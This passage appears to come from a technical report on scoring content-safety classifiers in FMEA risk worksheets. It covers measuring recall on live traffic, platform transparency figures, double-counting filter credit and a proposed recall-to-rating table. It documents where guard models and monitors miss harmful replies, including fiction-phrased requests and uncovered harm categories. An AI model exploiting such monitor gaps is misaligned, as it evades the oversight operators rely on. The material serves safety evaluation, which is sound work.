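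The type of false alarm also depends on which group the text is about. Text about disability was more likely than other text to be wrongly flagged as self-harm, and text about sexual orientation, whether gay or straight, as sexual content. A guard for the self-harm failure in the FMEA example could therefore block harmless answers to disabled users at a rate above its average false-alarm rate.

### False alarms in the FMEA worksheet

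When an application automatically withholds flagged replies, the prevalence of harmful replies hardly affects the occurrence score in the worksheet row for wrongly blocked answers. In the first table, when harmful replies become ten times rarer, the number of harmless replies that the guard flags changes by less than 1%.

The severity of a false alarm depends on which answer the user loses. Blocking an answer about Python is an annoyance, but blocking one about how to keep a suicidal friend safe could contribute to a death. The two cases should have separate rows in the FMEA, and the second needs a false-alarm rate measured on harmless text about suicide, which may be much higher than the average. Its detection score may also be poor, because a user who never sees the reply can't tell whether it was harmless. Unless the operator accepts appeals or checks a sample of blocked replies, there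 is no detection control and the score is 10.

False alarms don't reduce the detection credit in the self-harm row as long as blocking is automatic, because the guard catches the same share of harmful replies whatever its precision. They matter more if a person reviews each flagged reply and decides whether to block it. Detection then requires both the guard and the reviewer to be right:

share of harmful replies blocked = recall × share of correct alarms that the reviewer confirms

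With Llama Guard 4's rates, the reviewer would see about 16 false alarms for each correct one at 1% prevalence, and about 159 at 0.1%. A reviewer who dismisses many false alarms may start to dismiss correct ones too. If the reviewer confirmed only 70% of the correct alarms, the share of harmful replies blocked would fall from 69% to 48%. The 70% is invented, and the effect on reviewers is an inference, because these studies measured classifiers and not the people who review their alarms.

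An operator might also respond to complaints by raising the guard's threshold. Hu and colleagues judge even a 5% false-alarm rate unacceptable to users, though they did not measure this. In their test, cutting the first Llama Guard's false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% lowered its recall from 91% to 50%. An analyst who had based the detection score on the original threshold would have to rescore the row.

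## What has been measured on live traffic?

Companies publish few recall figures for content safety classifiers in operation, and most come from social media platforms rather than chatbots. Anthropic reports how often its classifiers flag real queries, but not how many harmful queries they miss. Eight large platforms reported recall under EU law for the second half of 2025, with values from 0.15% for user content on YouTube to 99.96% for YouTube's advertisements. This range probably reflects what each platform counted more than how well its classifiers work.

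### Finding the misses

Operators routinely learn about false alarms because reviewers look at flagged items and users complain about blocked ones. Usually nobody looks at the items that the classifier passes. Reviewing the flagged items gives precision, but recall also requires the number of harmful items among the unflagged ones. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) explains that someone has to look through the unflagged content to find that number.

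A random sample of that content is enough. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies and its output guard flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers judge 2,000 of the flagged replies harmful, so true alarms make up 0.2% of traffic. The operator then draws 3,000 replies at random from the 990,000 that the guard passed, and reviewers label them under the same policy. Each reply in the sample stands for 330 unflagged replies, so the operator multiplies the number of harmful ones by 330 to estimate the misses:

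recall = true alarms / (true alarms + estimated misses)

If the reviewers find no harmful replies, the estimated recall is 100%, but that is far more than the sample can prove. Even if 0.1% of the unflagged replies were harmful, a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the harmful share is therefore about 0.1%, or 990 replies, and the sample shows only that recall is above 2,000 / 2,990, or about 67%. (A handy approximation for this limit is 3 divided by the sample size.)

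| Harmful replies found in the 3,000 | Estimated misses | Upper limit on misses (95%) | Estimated recall | Lower limit on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 990 | 100% | 67% |
| 1 | 330 | 1,570 | 86% | 56% |
| 3 | 990 | 2,560 | 67% | 44% |

The same sample gives a weaker lower bound on recall when harm is rarer. If the guard raised only 200 true alarms per million replies, a sample of 3,000 with no harmful replies would show only that recall was above 17%.

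Reviewers' mistakes also affect these estimates. If they recognise only half of the harmful replies in the sample, the upper limit on misses doubles and the lower limit on recall drops from 67% to 50%. If they wrongly label one in every 1,000 harmless replies as harmful, they will report about three misses in the sample even when the guard missed nothing.

Operators can use their reviewers' time better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged replies scored just below the guard's threshold and the other 980,000 scored lower. Reviewers read 1,000 from the first group and find 30 harmful, then read 2,000 from the second and find one. Each reviewed reply represents 10 replies in the first group and 490 in the second, so the estimate is 30 × 10 + 1 × 490 = 790 misses, and recall is about 72%. Treating all 3,000 as one random sample would give an estimate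 of more than 10,000 misses and a recall of 16%.

This method, stratified sampling, saves a useful but limited amount of work. Wei and colleagues calculate that a simple random sample needs about 96,000 labels to estimate a harmful share of 1 in 1,000 to within 20%. In their study of six Reddit communities, stratifying reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%.

That study is a rare published estimate of recall on real content. The team labelled about 400 visible comments from December 2022 in each community for personal attacks. They estimated that moderators had removed about 10% of the personal attacks in r/politics and 84% of those in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because the team had no complete record of the removed comments and assumed that every one was a personal attack. This assumption especially inflates the estimate for r/legaladvice, whose moderators also remove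 many off-topic comments. The estimates also combine removals by people and by software, so they don't measure a classifier's recall.

Large companies can do this routinely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that samples a platform's views every day. It samples risky and widely seen content more heavily and uses weights to correct for this. A language model labels the sample, and the team checks its labels against a trusted set. The system has run for more than a year, but the platform keeps the absolute levels of violating content confidential, so a figure that is missing from the public record may still have been measured.

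### What complaints can establish

User reports set an upper limit on recall. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that each confirmed report of harmful content left online is a known miss. If users of the chatbot above reported 200 harmful replies that the guard had passed, and reviewers confirmed them all, recall could be no higher than 2,000 / 2,200, or 91%. Together with the sample of 3,000 replies, none of which was harmful, this would put recall between 67% and 91%.

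The ceiling is valid no matter how few users report problems, as long as the operator counts every harmful item it caught, including those caught by other filters. But a lack of reports is poor evidence of high recall. Someone who asked a chatbot for weapons instructions and got them has no reason to complain, and a user in crisis may not complain either.

Successful appeals similarly give a minimum for wrong removals. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. If each reversal corrected a real mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. This is a minimum for one minus precision, not for the false-alarm rate.

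The European Commission says that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own procedures. Users choose which decisions to contest, so the error rate across all decisions may differ from 30%. The figure also doesn't measure how much harmful content the platforms' classifiers missed.

### Anthropic's flag rates and OpenAI's monitors

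Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen for attempts to get help from its Claude models with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the newest version on real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The new version ran as a shadow deployment, which means it classified live traffic without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025.

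The team treats a lower flag rate as a sign of fewer false alarms, but it doesn't report how many of the flagged queries were harmless. Even if all of them were, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.05%, far below the rates of most guard models on public test sets. Those models cover many more kinds of harm, though, so they have more opportunities to raise false alarms.

The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates what the new design achieved. A system that Cunningham and colleagues built on the older design flagged only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate versions flagged 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one.

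Public data predicted the flag rates fairly well. The team had set the thresholds of the older design and one intermediate version to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the older design flagged 0.073% and the intermediate version flagged 0.038%. An operator could therefore use a set like WildChat to roughly forecast the number of flags, but would still need to check the forecast on its own users.

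False-alarm rates for some users can be much higher than the average over all users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false-alarm rates of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a harder science benchmark. A chemist who asks advanced questions could therefore trigger false alarms far more often than the average of 0.38%.

None of these traffic figures measures misses. Cunningham and colleagues separately tested how well the system stops harmful requests by recruiting people to attack it. They reported the number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which isn't the share of harmful requests that the classifiers catch in ordinary use.

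OpenAI combines automated detection of biological misuse with human reviewers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast first classifier that checks whether content is about biology, and a second that uses more compute and runs only when needed. Both stages must flag a harmful request for the system to catch it, so the recall of the whole system is lower than that of either stage unless one is perfect. If the first stage caught 95% of harmful requests and the second caught 80% of those, the system would catch 76%. Reviewers who see only what the second stage flags can't count the harmful requests that either stage missed.

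AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that an OpenAI monitor blocked 98.7% of identified risky prompts in simulations. This second-hand figure doesn't measure recall on live traffic, because the test left out prompts that nobody had identified as risky.

### What platforms report under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but it doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues showed why the definition matters by running a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments. The filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments, but it was nearly 95% accurate because about 94% of the comments weren't toxic.

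In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), the European Commission asks for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", along with the method used to obtain them. The wording is awkward because recall also depends on content that the software did not remove. A platform that looked only at removed items would find no misses, so its recall would always be 100%.

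Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results under the new rules, which cover July to December 2025. The last column below is a derived estimate of how much of each platform's test data violated its rules or the law. Writing A for accuracy, P for precision and R for recall, the violating share is

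(1 − A) / ((1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P)

The numerator is the share of items the classifier got wrong, and the denominator is the number of misses and false alarms per violating item. The formula assumes that all three measures come from the same data.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Miss rate | Violating share of the data (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 48% | 1% at most |
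| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 27% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 13% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 7% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 5% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 6.2% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 1.4% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 99.85% | about 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 0.04% | about 59% |

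(The Facebook and Instagram shares allow for rounding, since neither platform can be exactly 100% accurate with the recall it reports.)

The high recalls of TikTok, X and Pinterest are much less impressive given the last column, where violating posts make up three quarters or more of the test data. That share is implausibly high for everything people post on these platforms, so the test data probably came from content that software or users had already flagged. Violating posts that nobody noticed would be missing from such data and could not count as misses. These recalls may therefore measure how often the software agrees with reviewers about suspicious content, which is easier than finding violations among all posts.

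The Facebook, Instagram and YouTube figures are more consistent with a sample of ordinary content. If they came from such a sample, these platforms did count misses, and Facebook's automated systems missed nearly half of the violating content. Trujillo and colleagues note that recall differs by 21 points between Facebook and Instagram, although the two share guidelines, infrastructure and moderation staff. The type of content or the way Meta measured recall could explain the gap.

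YouTube's figures imply that about 10,800 in every million items of user content were violating and that its automated systems caught about 16 of them. Software that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy, 98.9%. Such low recall may mean that YouTube counted only removals made without human involvement, in which case the figure would not measure how much its software detects. On advertisements, YouTube reports almost 100% recall, but more than half of the items in that data were violating.

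Snapchat reports a precision of 94%, a recall of 95% and an accuracy of 84%. These figures can't all come from the same data, because that precision and recall would make accuracy at least 89%, whatever the mix of content. Snapchat may have averaged results from different systems or countries.

It is also uncertain which decisions some of the figures cover. X reports near-perfect results for its automated moderation, but in the EU's public database of moderation actions it marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated. Trujillo and colleagues also found that only Facebook and Instagram broke their figures down by all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

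The DSA leaves platforms a lot of freedom in how they calculate accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could define accuracy as the share of its decisions that users didn't get overturned. This would count only wrong removals as errors, and the platform could improve its score by granting fewer appeals. The Commission's template also has a part where platforms state how much violating content users were exposed to, for example as a share of all views. Measuring that properly requires a sample of content that is still online, so it could reveal misses. But outsiders can't simply combine a share of views with a number of removed posts to get recall, because some posts have far more views than others.

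Even a well-measured recall from one of these platforms would be weak evidence of the recall of a chatbot's output guard, because the platforms run their own systems on posts, videos and advertisements, under their own rules, while the guard judges a chatbot's replies.

### Services with no published recall

There appear to be no public measurements of recall on live traffic for OpenAI's moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers or Llama Guard. Meta publishes Llama Guard's recall only on its own test sets.

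In 2023, Lin and colleagues measured a recall of 11.7% for OpenAI's service on real prompts from ToxicChat. This is the nearest substitute for a live-traffic measurement of the service. It includes misses, but OpenAI has since replaced the model.

A chatbot operator has the replies that the classifier passed and can sample them without the provider's help, so it doesn't have to wait for the provider to publish a figure.

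## How does an FMEA turn detection ability into a rating?

FMEA has no single rule for turning detection ability into a rating. Some scales rate how likely a control is to detect the failure, and others rate how well established the detection method is. Few scales attach percentages to their ratings, and the percentages differ between scales. A control that detects 75% of failures gets a 5 on one scale and would get about a 3 on another. For a content safety classifier, the rating also depends on what the application does with a flag, because recording a harmful reply doesn't keep it from the user.

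### Detection scales side by side

Older scales mostly describe the likelihood of detection in words. The one from Mississippi State University runs from 1, "almost certain", to 10, "almost impossible" (other versions call a 10 "absolute uncertainty"). It gives numerical failure rates for occurrence but no numerical rates for detection. O'Reilly's *FMEA Severity, Occurrence, Detection Tables*, an appendix to a book on process improvement, uses rough frequencies instead. Oddly, it gives a control that detects the failure "sometimes" a 3, which is a better score than it gives one that detects the failure half the time.

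Other scales rate detection by the type of inspection. For manufacturing, Anderson (2001) gives a 2 to automatic inspection of every item and a 7 to manual inspection of every item during the process. The percentages in his table are the share of items inspected, not of defects found, so an output guard that checks every reply would meet the 100% requirement even if it missed most harmful replies. For equipment in service, Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale* (2018) gives the best three scores to automatic, continuous monitoring.

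The car industry moved further from rating detection by likelihood in 2019, when AIAG, a North American industry group, and VDA, its German counterpart, published a joint handbook. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists completely revised severity, occurrence and detection tables among the changes. The new detection score depends on the maturity of the detection method and the opportunity for detection. *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018), a set of slides from VDA's quality management centre (QMC), contains drafts of the tables and describes them as nonbinding.

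The published handbook kept maturity as a criterion. The Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020), a bilingual list of corrections, gives a detection score of 7 to a new, unproven test method that a team uses early enough to change its production tools. Before the correction, a proven method used late in development got the same score. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another car industry standard, has since adopted content from the handbook.

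Some FMEA software ties detection scores to percentages. DSI International's *Risk Priority and Criticality Calculations in FMECA*, a help page for one such program, says users can set the minimum detection percentage for each score. In its example, 75% detection gets a 5, because DSI deliberately skewed the numbers to emphasise failures that are hard to detect.

| Scale | What gets a 1 | What gets a middling score | Percentage of failures detected |
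|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi State University | Controls are almost certain to detect the failure | 5: moderate likelihood | None |
| O'Reilly | Controls always detect it | 5: half the time | Only in words |
| Anderson, manufacturing | Automatic inspection of every item, with routine calibration | 5: some statistical process control, plus final inspection of every item | None (share inspected only) |
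| Accendo Reliability, in service | Automatic, continuous monitoring detects it | 5: planned periodic monitoring possibly detects it | None |
| VDA QMC draft, product design | A previously validated method detects the causes | 4: a proven procedure with a new pattern of use | None |
| VDA QMC draft, monitoring in use | The system always detects it and responds in time, in any condition | 5: detection and response in very many conditions | None |
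| DSI International | Chosen by the user | 5: 75% in the example | Yes |

The radiography scale from the FMEA example also uses percentages. A control that detects 75% of failures falls just below the scale's range for a 2, so it would presumably get a 3.

The international FMEA standard is less specific. IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), also known as IEC 60812, covers software and human actions as well as hardware, but it puts the RPN in an informative (non-binding) annex. Its list of tables includes no table of detection criteria, although the previous edition, IEC (2006), had one. One of the 2018 edition's examples ranks failures without considering detectability. An analyst who writes only "in accordance with IEC 60812" therefore hasn't defined a detection score of 2.

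### Is the rating a probability of detection?

The case for using a probability is that it relates directly to harm. If one in 2,000 of a chatbot's replies is harmful, a million replies include about 500 harmful ones. An output guard with 80% recall lets 100 of them through, and one with 40% recall lets 300 through. A score based on recall would reflect that difference, and other people could check the measurement.

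Scales based on the detection method can hide a large difference in miss rates. Accendo Reliability's scale gives a 2 if automatic, continuous monitoring will "most likely" detect the failure and a 3 if it "possibly" will. The guard with 80% recall could reasonably get a 2 and the guard with 40% recall a 3. In the self-harm row, where severity is 9 and occurrence is 4, their RPNs would be 72 and 108. The weaker guard's RPN would be only one and a half times as high, although it lets through three times as many harmful replies.

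The argument against using a probability is that analysts often have to guess it because they have no data. Bauer (1999), in *Objective Detection Ranking Guidelines for Performing Process Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, complained that AIAG's criteria at the time were subjective and that people could easily skew the RPN with them. He proposed scoring controls by whether they catch the cause or the failure, how far from the source they catch it, and whether the inspection is manual or automatic. Analysts can agree on whether a control is automatic even if they disagree about whether it is "very likely" to work. Levinson (2020) also welcomed the 2019 handbook's qualitative approach as an improvement on the earlier quantitative one.

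The rating also depends on the quality of the test, which a single probability can conceal. In an example from Quality Magazine, a road durability test reproduces the worst impacts a car part will experience, but the tested part is not as thin as the specification allows, and the engineers haven't measured all the properties of its material. The test therefore gets a 6 for thickness and a 7 for material. Recall measured on blatantly harmful replies has much the same weakness as the test on a thick part, because the analyst may learn little about the hardest cases even if the result is correct.

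For a content filter, it seems better to read the detection rating as a probability. An operator can run the filter on labelled replies and count the misses, so the main argument for scoring the method instead, that detection probabilities are usually unknown, is weaker here. The method's maturity still helps in judging whether the measured recall will hold in the operator's own application. It can't replace the measurement, because a well-established filter may have long missed the same kind of reply.

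### Prevention controls and detection controls

Prevention controls make a failure less likely, and detection controls find the failure or its cause before the failure reaches the user. In VDA QMC's draft, prevention controls count towards the occurrence score and detection controls towards the detection score. For a chatbot, safety training that makes the model less likely to write self-harm instructions is a prevention control. An output guard that blocks the instructions after the model has written them is a detection control.

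However, the draft for product design counts only detection before the design goes into production. On that reading, a chatbot's detection controls are the tests its developers run before release, and an output guard in live use is part of the product. The self-harm row treats each reply like an item leaving a factory and the guard as the final inspection. This is closer to the draft for manufacturing processes, which counts detection before the product is shipped.

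The handbook has a separate method for faults that a system detects during use, called the supplemental FMEA for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR). According to Quality Training Portal, a training site, FMEA-MSR replaces the occurrence and detection scores with frequency and monitoring scores. The monitoring score covers the response to a fault as well as its detection, so it fits an output guard better than the design scale does.

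A prompt filter is harder to classify, because an analyst could defend calling it either a prevention control or a detection control. It prevents the failure by catching the harmful request before the chatbot can answer, but it does this by detecting a cause. VDA QMC's manufacturing draft gives a detection score of 2 to proven controls that detect an error and stop the defective product from being made, and a prompt filter works in a similar way. The occurrence score should be for harmful replies with the filter on if it counts as prevention, and without the filter if it counts as detection.

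An output filter that blocks replies gets credit only if it acts in time. The corrected handbook requires the system to respond within the "fault tolerant time interval", the shortest time in which the fault could lead to harm if no safety mechanism acted. Without monitoring, or without a response in that time, the monitoring score is 10. A filter that checks the complete reply before the user sees any of it meets the requirement whenever it flags a harmful reply. A filter that checks a streamed reply only after the user has seen it may respond too late.

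A classifier that only logs harmful replies should normally get a 10 as well, because nothing in the application stops the reply. It could get a much better score on Accendo Reliability's scale, which is worded in terms of detection and not response. A log could justify a rating below 10 if the harm takes longer to happen. For example, a chatbot might help someone plan a fraud that will take two weeks, while staff review the log every day and can stop the fraud in time. The analyst would then need to know how many of these replies the staff act on as well as how many the classifier flags.

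Developers can also use logged replies to retrain the chatbot. The occurrence score should improve only if they then measure a lower rate of harmful replies, and that improvement is due to the retraining rather than the logging itself.

In an FMEA-MSR, a system's response can also reduce the severity of the effect. When a guard blocks self-harm instructions, the user gets a refusal, which is usually much less harmful. But a reply that the guard misses is as harmful as it would be without the guard, so a severity score based on the refusal applies only to the replies that the guard catches.

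Even a very good monitoring score might not lower the priority of the self-harm row. The new handbook replaces the RPN with an action priority of high, medium or low, which gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection (AIAG and VDA, 2019). VDA QMC's draft for FMEA-MSR gives effects on health a severity of 10. At that severity, any failure cause that occurs at least occasionally in use has a high priority, whatever its monitoring score. A busy chatbot that writes self-harm instructions once in 2,000 replies would easily meet that condition. A high priority still allows release, but the team must either improve the controls or document why the existing ones are adequate. The measured recall would be important evidence of their adequacy.

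### How one filter gets credit twice

Suppose the output guard in the self-harm row catches 90% of harmful replies. If the chatbot writes one harmful reply in every 2,000, the guard misses a tenth of these, so one harmful reply in every 20,000 replies reaches a user. On Mississippi State University's scale, that would lower the occurrence score from 4 to 3. The analyst could also use the guard to lower the detection score from 10 to the 2 claimed in the example.

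| Where the guard gets credit | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9 | 4 | 10 | 360 |
| Occurrence only | 9 | 3 | 10 | 270 |
| Detection only | 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 |
| Both | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |

The last row is wrong because it counts the guard's effect twice. The occurrence score of 3 is already based on the harmful replies left after the guard removes 90% of them, but the detection score is set as if the guard could catch most of those too. Together, the scores imply that users receive one harmful reply in 200,000, when they actually receive one in 20,000.

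The size of the error depends on the miss rate:

true rate of harmful replies / rate after double crediting = 1 / miss rate

Double crediting distorts the estimate most for filters with the lowest miss rates. With a miss rate of 31%, which Meta reports for Llama Guard 4 on English replies, the true rate is about three times the double-credited estimate. With a miss rate of 5%, it is 20 times the estimate.

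Double crediting can also change what a team does. If the analyst had given the guard a detection score of 3, the correct RPN would be 108, and double crediting would reduce it to 81. Quality Magazine describes a typical company rule that requires action only for RPNs above 100, so under that rule the team would no longer have to act.

An analyst can make this double-counting mistake by accident. Suppose a team bases the occurrence score on the number of harmful replies that users received last month. If the guard was on that month, the count already includes its effect. Another team might measure a hosted chatbot's replies without realising that the provider filters them. To avoid this, the team should record in the worksheet whether each filter was on when the occurrence rate was measured.

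VDA QMC's draft for manufacturing scores both occurrence and detection as 1 when the shape of a part or the process makes the defect physically impossible, since there is then nothing to detect. The draft treats a 1 in only one of the two columns as an error. A content filter that misses some harmful replies doesn't make them impossible, so it doesn't meet this condition.

An FMEA can credit a prompt filter in the occurrence column and an output filter in the detection column, but the output filter's recall must be measured on harmful replies to prompts that the prompt filter passed. Suppose the prompt filter stops 80% of the harmful requests that would otherwise produce a harmful reply. If the output filter caught 80% of the remaining harmful replies, 4% of the original total would get through. If it caught only half of them, because both filters miss the same disguised requests, 10% would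 get through. Such overlap is a realistic concern because Lenin and colleagues found that an early version of their output guard relied mostly on the prompt.

### Diagnostic coverage in functional safety

Functional safety engineers have a measure of detection that is a percentage from the start. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, diagnostic coverage is the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect:

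diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

Ansys' *FMEDA and Diagnostic Coverage Metrics* describes failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), a version of FMEA that grew out of this standard and examines the diagnostics built into a system. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, refines the method. The corrected AIAG and VDA handbook refers to ISO 26262 for details on determining how effective monitoring is.

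IEC 61508 uses three levels of coverage: low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%). The last column below uses each level as a minimum for recall on harmful replies.

| Level | Dangerous failures missed | Classifiers that would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Below low | More than 40% | Llama Guard 4 in the test by Liu and colleagues (recall 52.5%) |
| Low | 40% at most | Llama Guard 4 in Meta's test (69%), Qwen3Guard 4B in strict mode (82.4%) |
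| Medium | 10% at most | GPT-5.2 as a judge of clear-cut replies (95.4%) |
| High | 1% at most | None of these |

These levels are much stricter than the radiography scale. A recall of 80% gets a 2 on that scale but only reaches the "low" level on this one. The word "low" could also mislead an analyst used to FMEA, where a low detection score means good detection.

Recall and diagnostic coverage are both shares of the failures alone. But coverage weights each type of failure by how often it occurs, while published recalls often give every category the same weight. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful replies about weapons, 60% of those about self-harm and 30% of those about fraud. The equal-weight average is 60%, just enough for the low coverage level. But if 10% of the chatbot's harmful replies are about weapons, 20% about self-harm and 70% about fraud, the guard catches only 42% of them.

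Other parts of the comparison don't hold for text. An engineer can list the ways a circuit component fails and often look up how frequently each one happens. There is no such list for harmful replies, and new users or a new version of the chatbot can change which kinds occur and how often. Companies also disagree about whether a reply containing profanity is harmful, whereas a short circuit is a fault under any company's policy. An analyst could therefore calculate coverage precisely for the wrong set of failures.

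A classifier's misses are also repeatable, whereas coverage figures usually describe hardware faults that occur at unpredictable times. A guard model with fixed settings normally gives the same text the same score every time, so a harmful reply that it misses once will get through again. A recall of 90% therefore doesn't mean that each harmful reply has a 10% chance of getting through, because some may always get through and others never. If a reply that always gets through answers a common question, many users could receive it.

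The guard and the chatbot may also fail on the same requests, such as those phrased as fiction in the FMEA example. The recall of 24% in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* covers only harmful requests that the chatbot had answered, so it is closer to diagnostic coverage than recall on all harmful requests.

### Published FMEAs of language-model systems

Analysts have few worked examples to follow. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, list FMECA, a form of FMEA that also ranks failures, among the methods that are uncommon or entirely new in AI. They suggest scanning a language model's inputs and outputs with several different filters to stop it from leaking data. They give no detection rating or measured recall for the filters, so the suggestion can't serve as a precedent for rating a filter.

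Gutfraind and Bier prefer qualitative methods because a full probabilistic analysis requires listing everything that could go wrong and estimating how often each failure will happen, which they consider impractical for these systems. They expect risk managers to rely more on measured frequencies as data becomes available. Their objection is convincing for a chatbot as a whole but weaker for a single worksheet row, where the analyst has already named the failure and can test the filter on examples of it.

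An analyst who borrows a detection score from another chatbot's FMEA also needs the recall behind it, the type of harmful reply it applies to, the filter's threshold and what the application did with flagged replies. Without these details, the analyst can't tell whether a 2 was given to a filter that blocks replies or one that only logs them.

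## What detection rating do the measured rates support?

An output filter that caught 138 of 200 harmful replies, or 69%, supports a detection rating of about 7, provided the replies were examples of the failure mode in the worksheet row. A rating of 3 would require a recall of about 99%. Even GPT-5.2, judging clear-cut replies, reached only 95.4%. Both ratings come from a proposed conversion table that is not part of any standard.

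### From failure mode to rating

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Name the failure mode narrowly enough for two reviewers to agree on what counts. "Harmful output" is too broad, but "an English reply gives instructions for self-harm" will do.
2. Check that the classifier's taxonomy covers it. If it doesn't, the rating is 10.
3. Find or measure recall for that category, in the chatbot's language, on prompts for an input guard or on replies for an output guard.
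4. Replace the recall with the lower limit of its 95% confidence interval.
5. Confirm that a flag stops the reply before the user sees it. If it doesn't, the rating is normally 10.
6. Read the rating from a table that the team fixed before it ran the test.
7. Record the model version, the threshold and the test beside the rating, and test again when the model or the threshold changes.

Checking the taxonomy means reading the category definitions as well as the names. On the Llama Guard 4 model card that NVIDIA hosts, the suicide and self-harm category covers replies that "enable, encourage, or endorse" intentional self-harm. That clearly includes instructions for self-harm, but probably not a reply that overlooks a user's signs of crisis and continues the conversation cheerfully. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu et al., 2025), a collection of documented chatbot failures, lists failing to direct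 vulnerable users to professional help as a hazard. The two failures need separate rows in the FMEA, and Llama Guard 4 should be credited with detecting replies that overlook a crisis only if a test shows that it catches them.

The measurements support a detection rating of 10 for a harm the classifier doesn't cover. In *Poly-Guard*, Azure AI Content Safety caught 0.0% of the harmful finance items and 0.3% of the legal ones. OpenAI's omni-moderation caught 9.1% and 4.8%.

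Whether a flag blocks anything depends on the settings. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes an "annotate only" option, available with approval, that returns labels to the application and blocks nothing. For streamed replies, AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes a default mode that holds back each portion of a reply until the filter has checked it. Microsoft also offers an asynchronous filter that lets text through immediately and sends its signal later. Microsoft warns that users may therefore see harmful passages.

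Streaming can also lower recall, because a filter that reads a reply in portions may miss something that is obvious from the whole reply. The team should run its test in the mode the application uses.

The model version belongs in the worksheet because a newer version can be worse at detecting a particular harm. *Poly-Guard* includes a set of items based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2% of the harmful items in that set, the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 caught 24.5%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 3.4%, although its taxonomy has a privacy category. If engineers upgraded the guard without repeating the test, the worksheet would keep an unsupported rating based on the older version.

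### Turning recall into a rating

Recall is easier to relate to harm as a reduction factor, the number by which the filter divides the harmful replies that reach users:

reduction factor = 1 / (1 − recall)

A recall of 69% gives a factor of 3.2, 84% gives 6.3, 90% gives 10 and 99% gives 100. Equal gains in recall are therefore far from equal in effect. Going from 69% to 84% roughly halves the harmful replies that get through, while going from 90% to 99%, a smaller gain in points, cuts them to a tenth. (With two filters in series, an analyst may multiply their miss rates only if the filters miss independently.)

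The proposed table follows the reduction factor.

| Detection rating | Lower limit of recall, at least | Reduction factor | Harmful replies passed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No minimum; also for harms that are uncovered, untested or not blocked | 1 | Up to 1,000 |
| 9 | 20% | 1.25 | 800 |
| 8 | 40% | 1.7 | 600 |
| 7 | 60% | 2.5 | 400 |
| 6 | 80% | 5 | 200 |
| 5 | 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 95% | 20 | 50 |
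| 3 | 99% | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 | Not available to a classifier | | |

Three of the thresholds, recalls of 60%, 90% and 99%, are the low, medium and high levels of diagnostic coverage in IEC 61508. The table gives them detection ratings of 7, 5 and 3. Those ratings and the other thresholds are judgements, although 80% is a natural midpoint between 60% and 90% because the factor doubles at each step, from 2.5 at 60% to 5 at 80% and 10 at 90%.

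O'Reilly states that a team can set its own levels. Quality Magazine's *Learn an optimal method for establishing Design FMEA ratings* calls the typical detection table highly subjective and says this makes consistent ratings difficult. For example, Mississippi State University says that if one member rates detection 2 and another rates it 6, the team may record a 4. With a measured recall and a fixed table, members have much less to disagree about. The university also tells teams to choose the higher number when a value falls between two, and using the lower confidence limit is similarly cautious.

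Other tables are defensible, and the choice has a large effect. A looser rule could set the rating at ten times the miss rate, rounded to a whole number and never below 1, which reproduces the two bands quoted earlier from the radiography scale. A stricter rule could add two points to every rating in the proposed table, capped at 10. This might suit a team that must rely on someone else's test.

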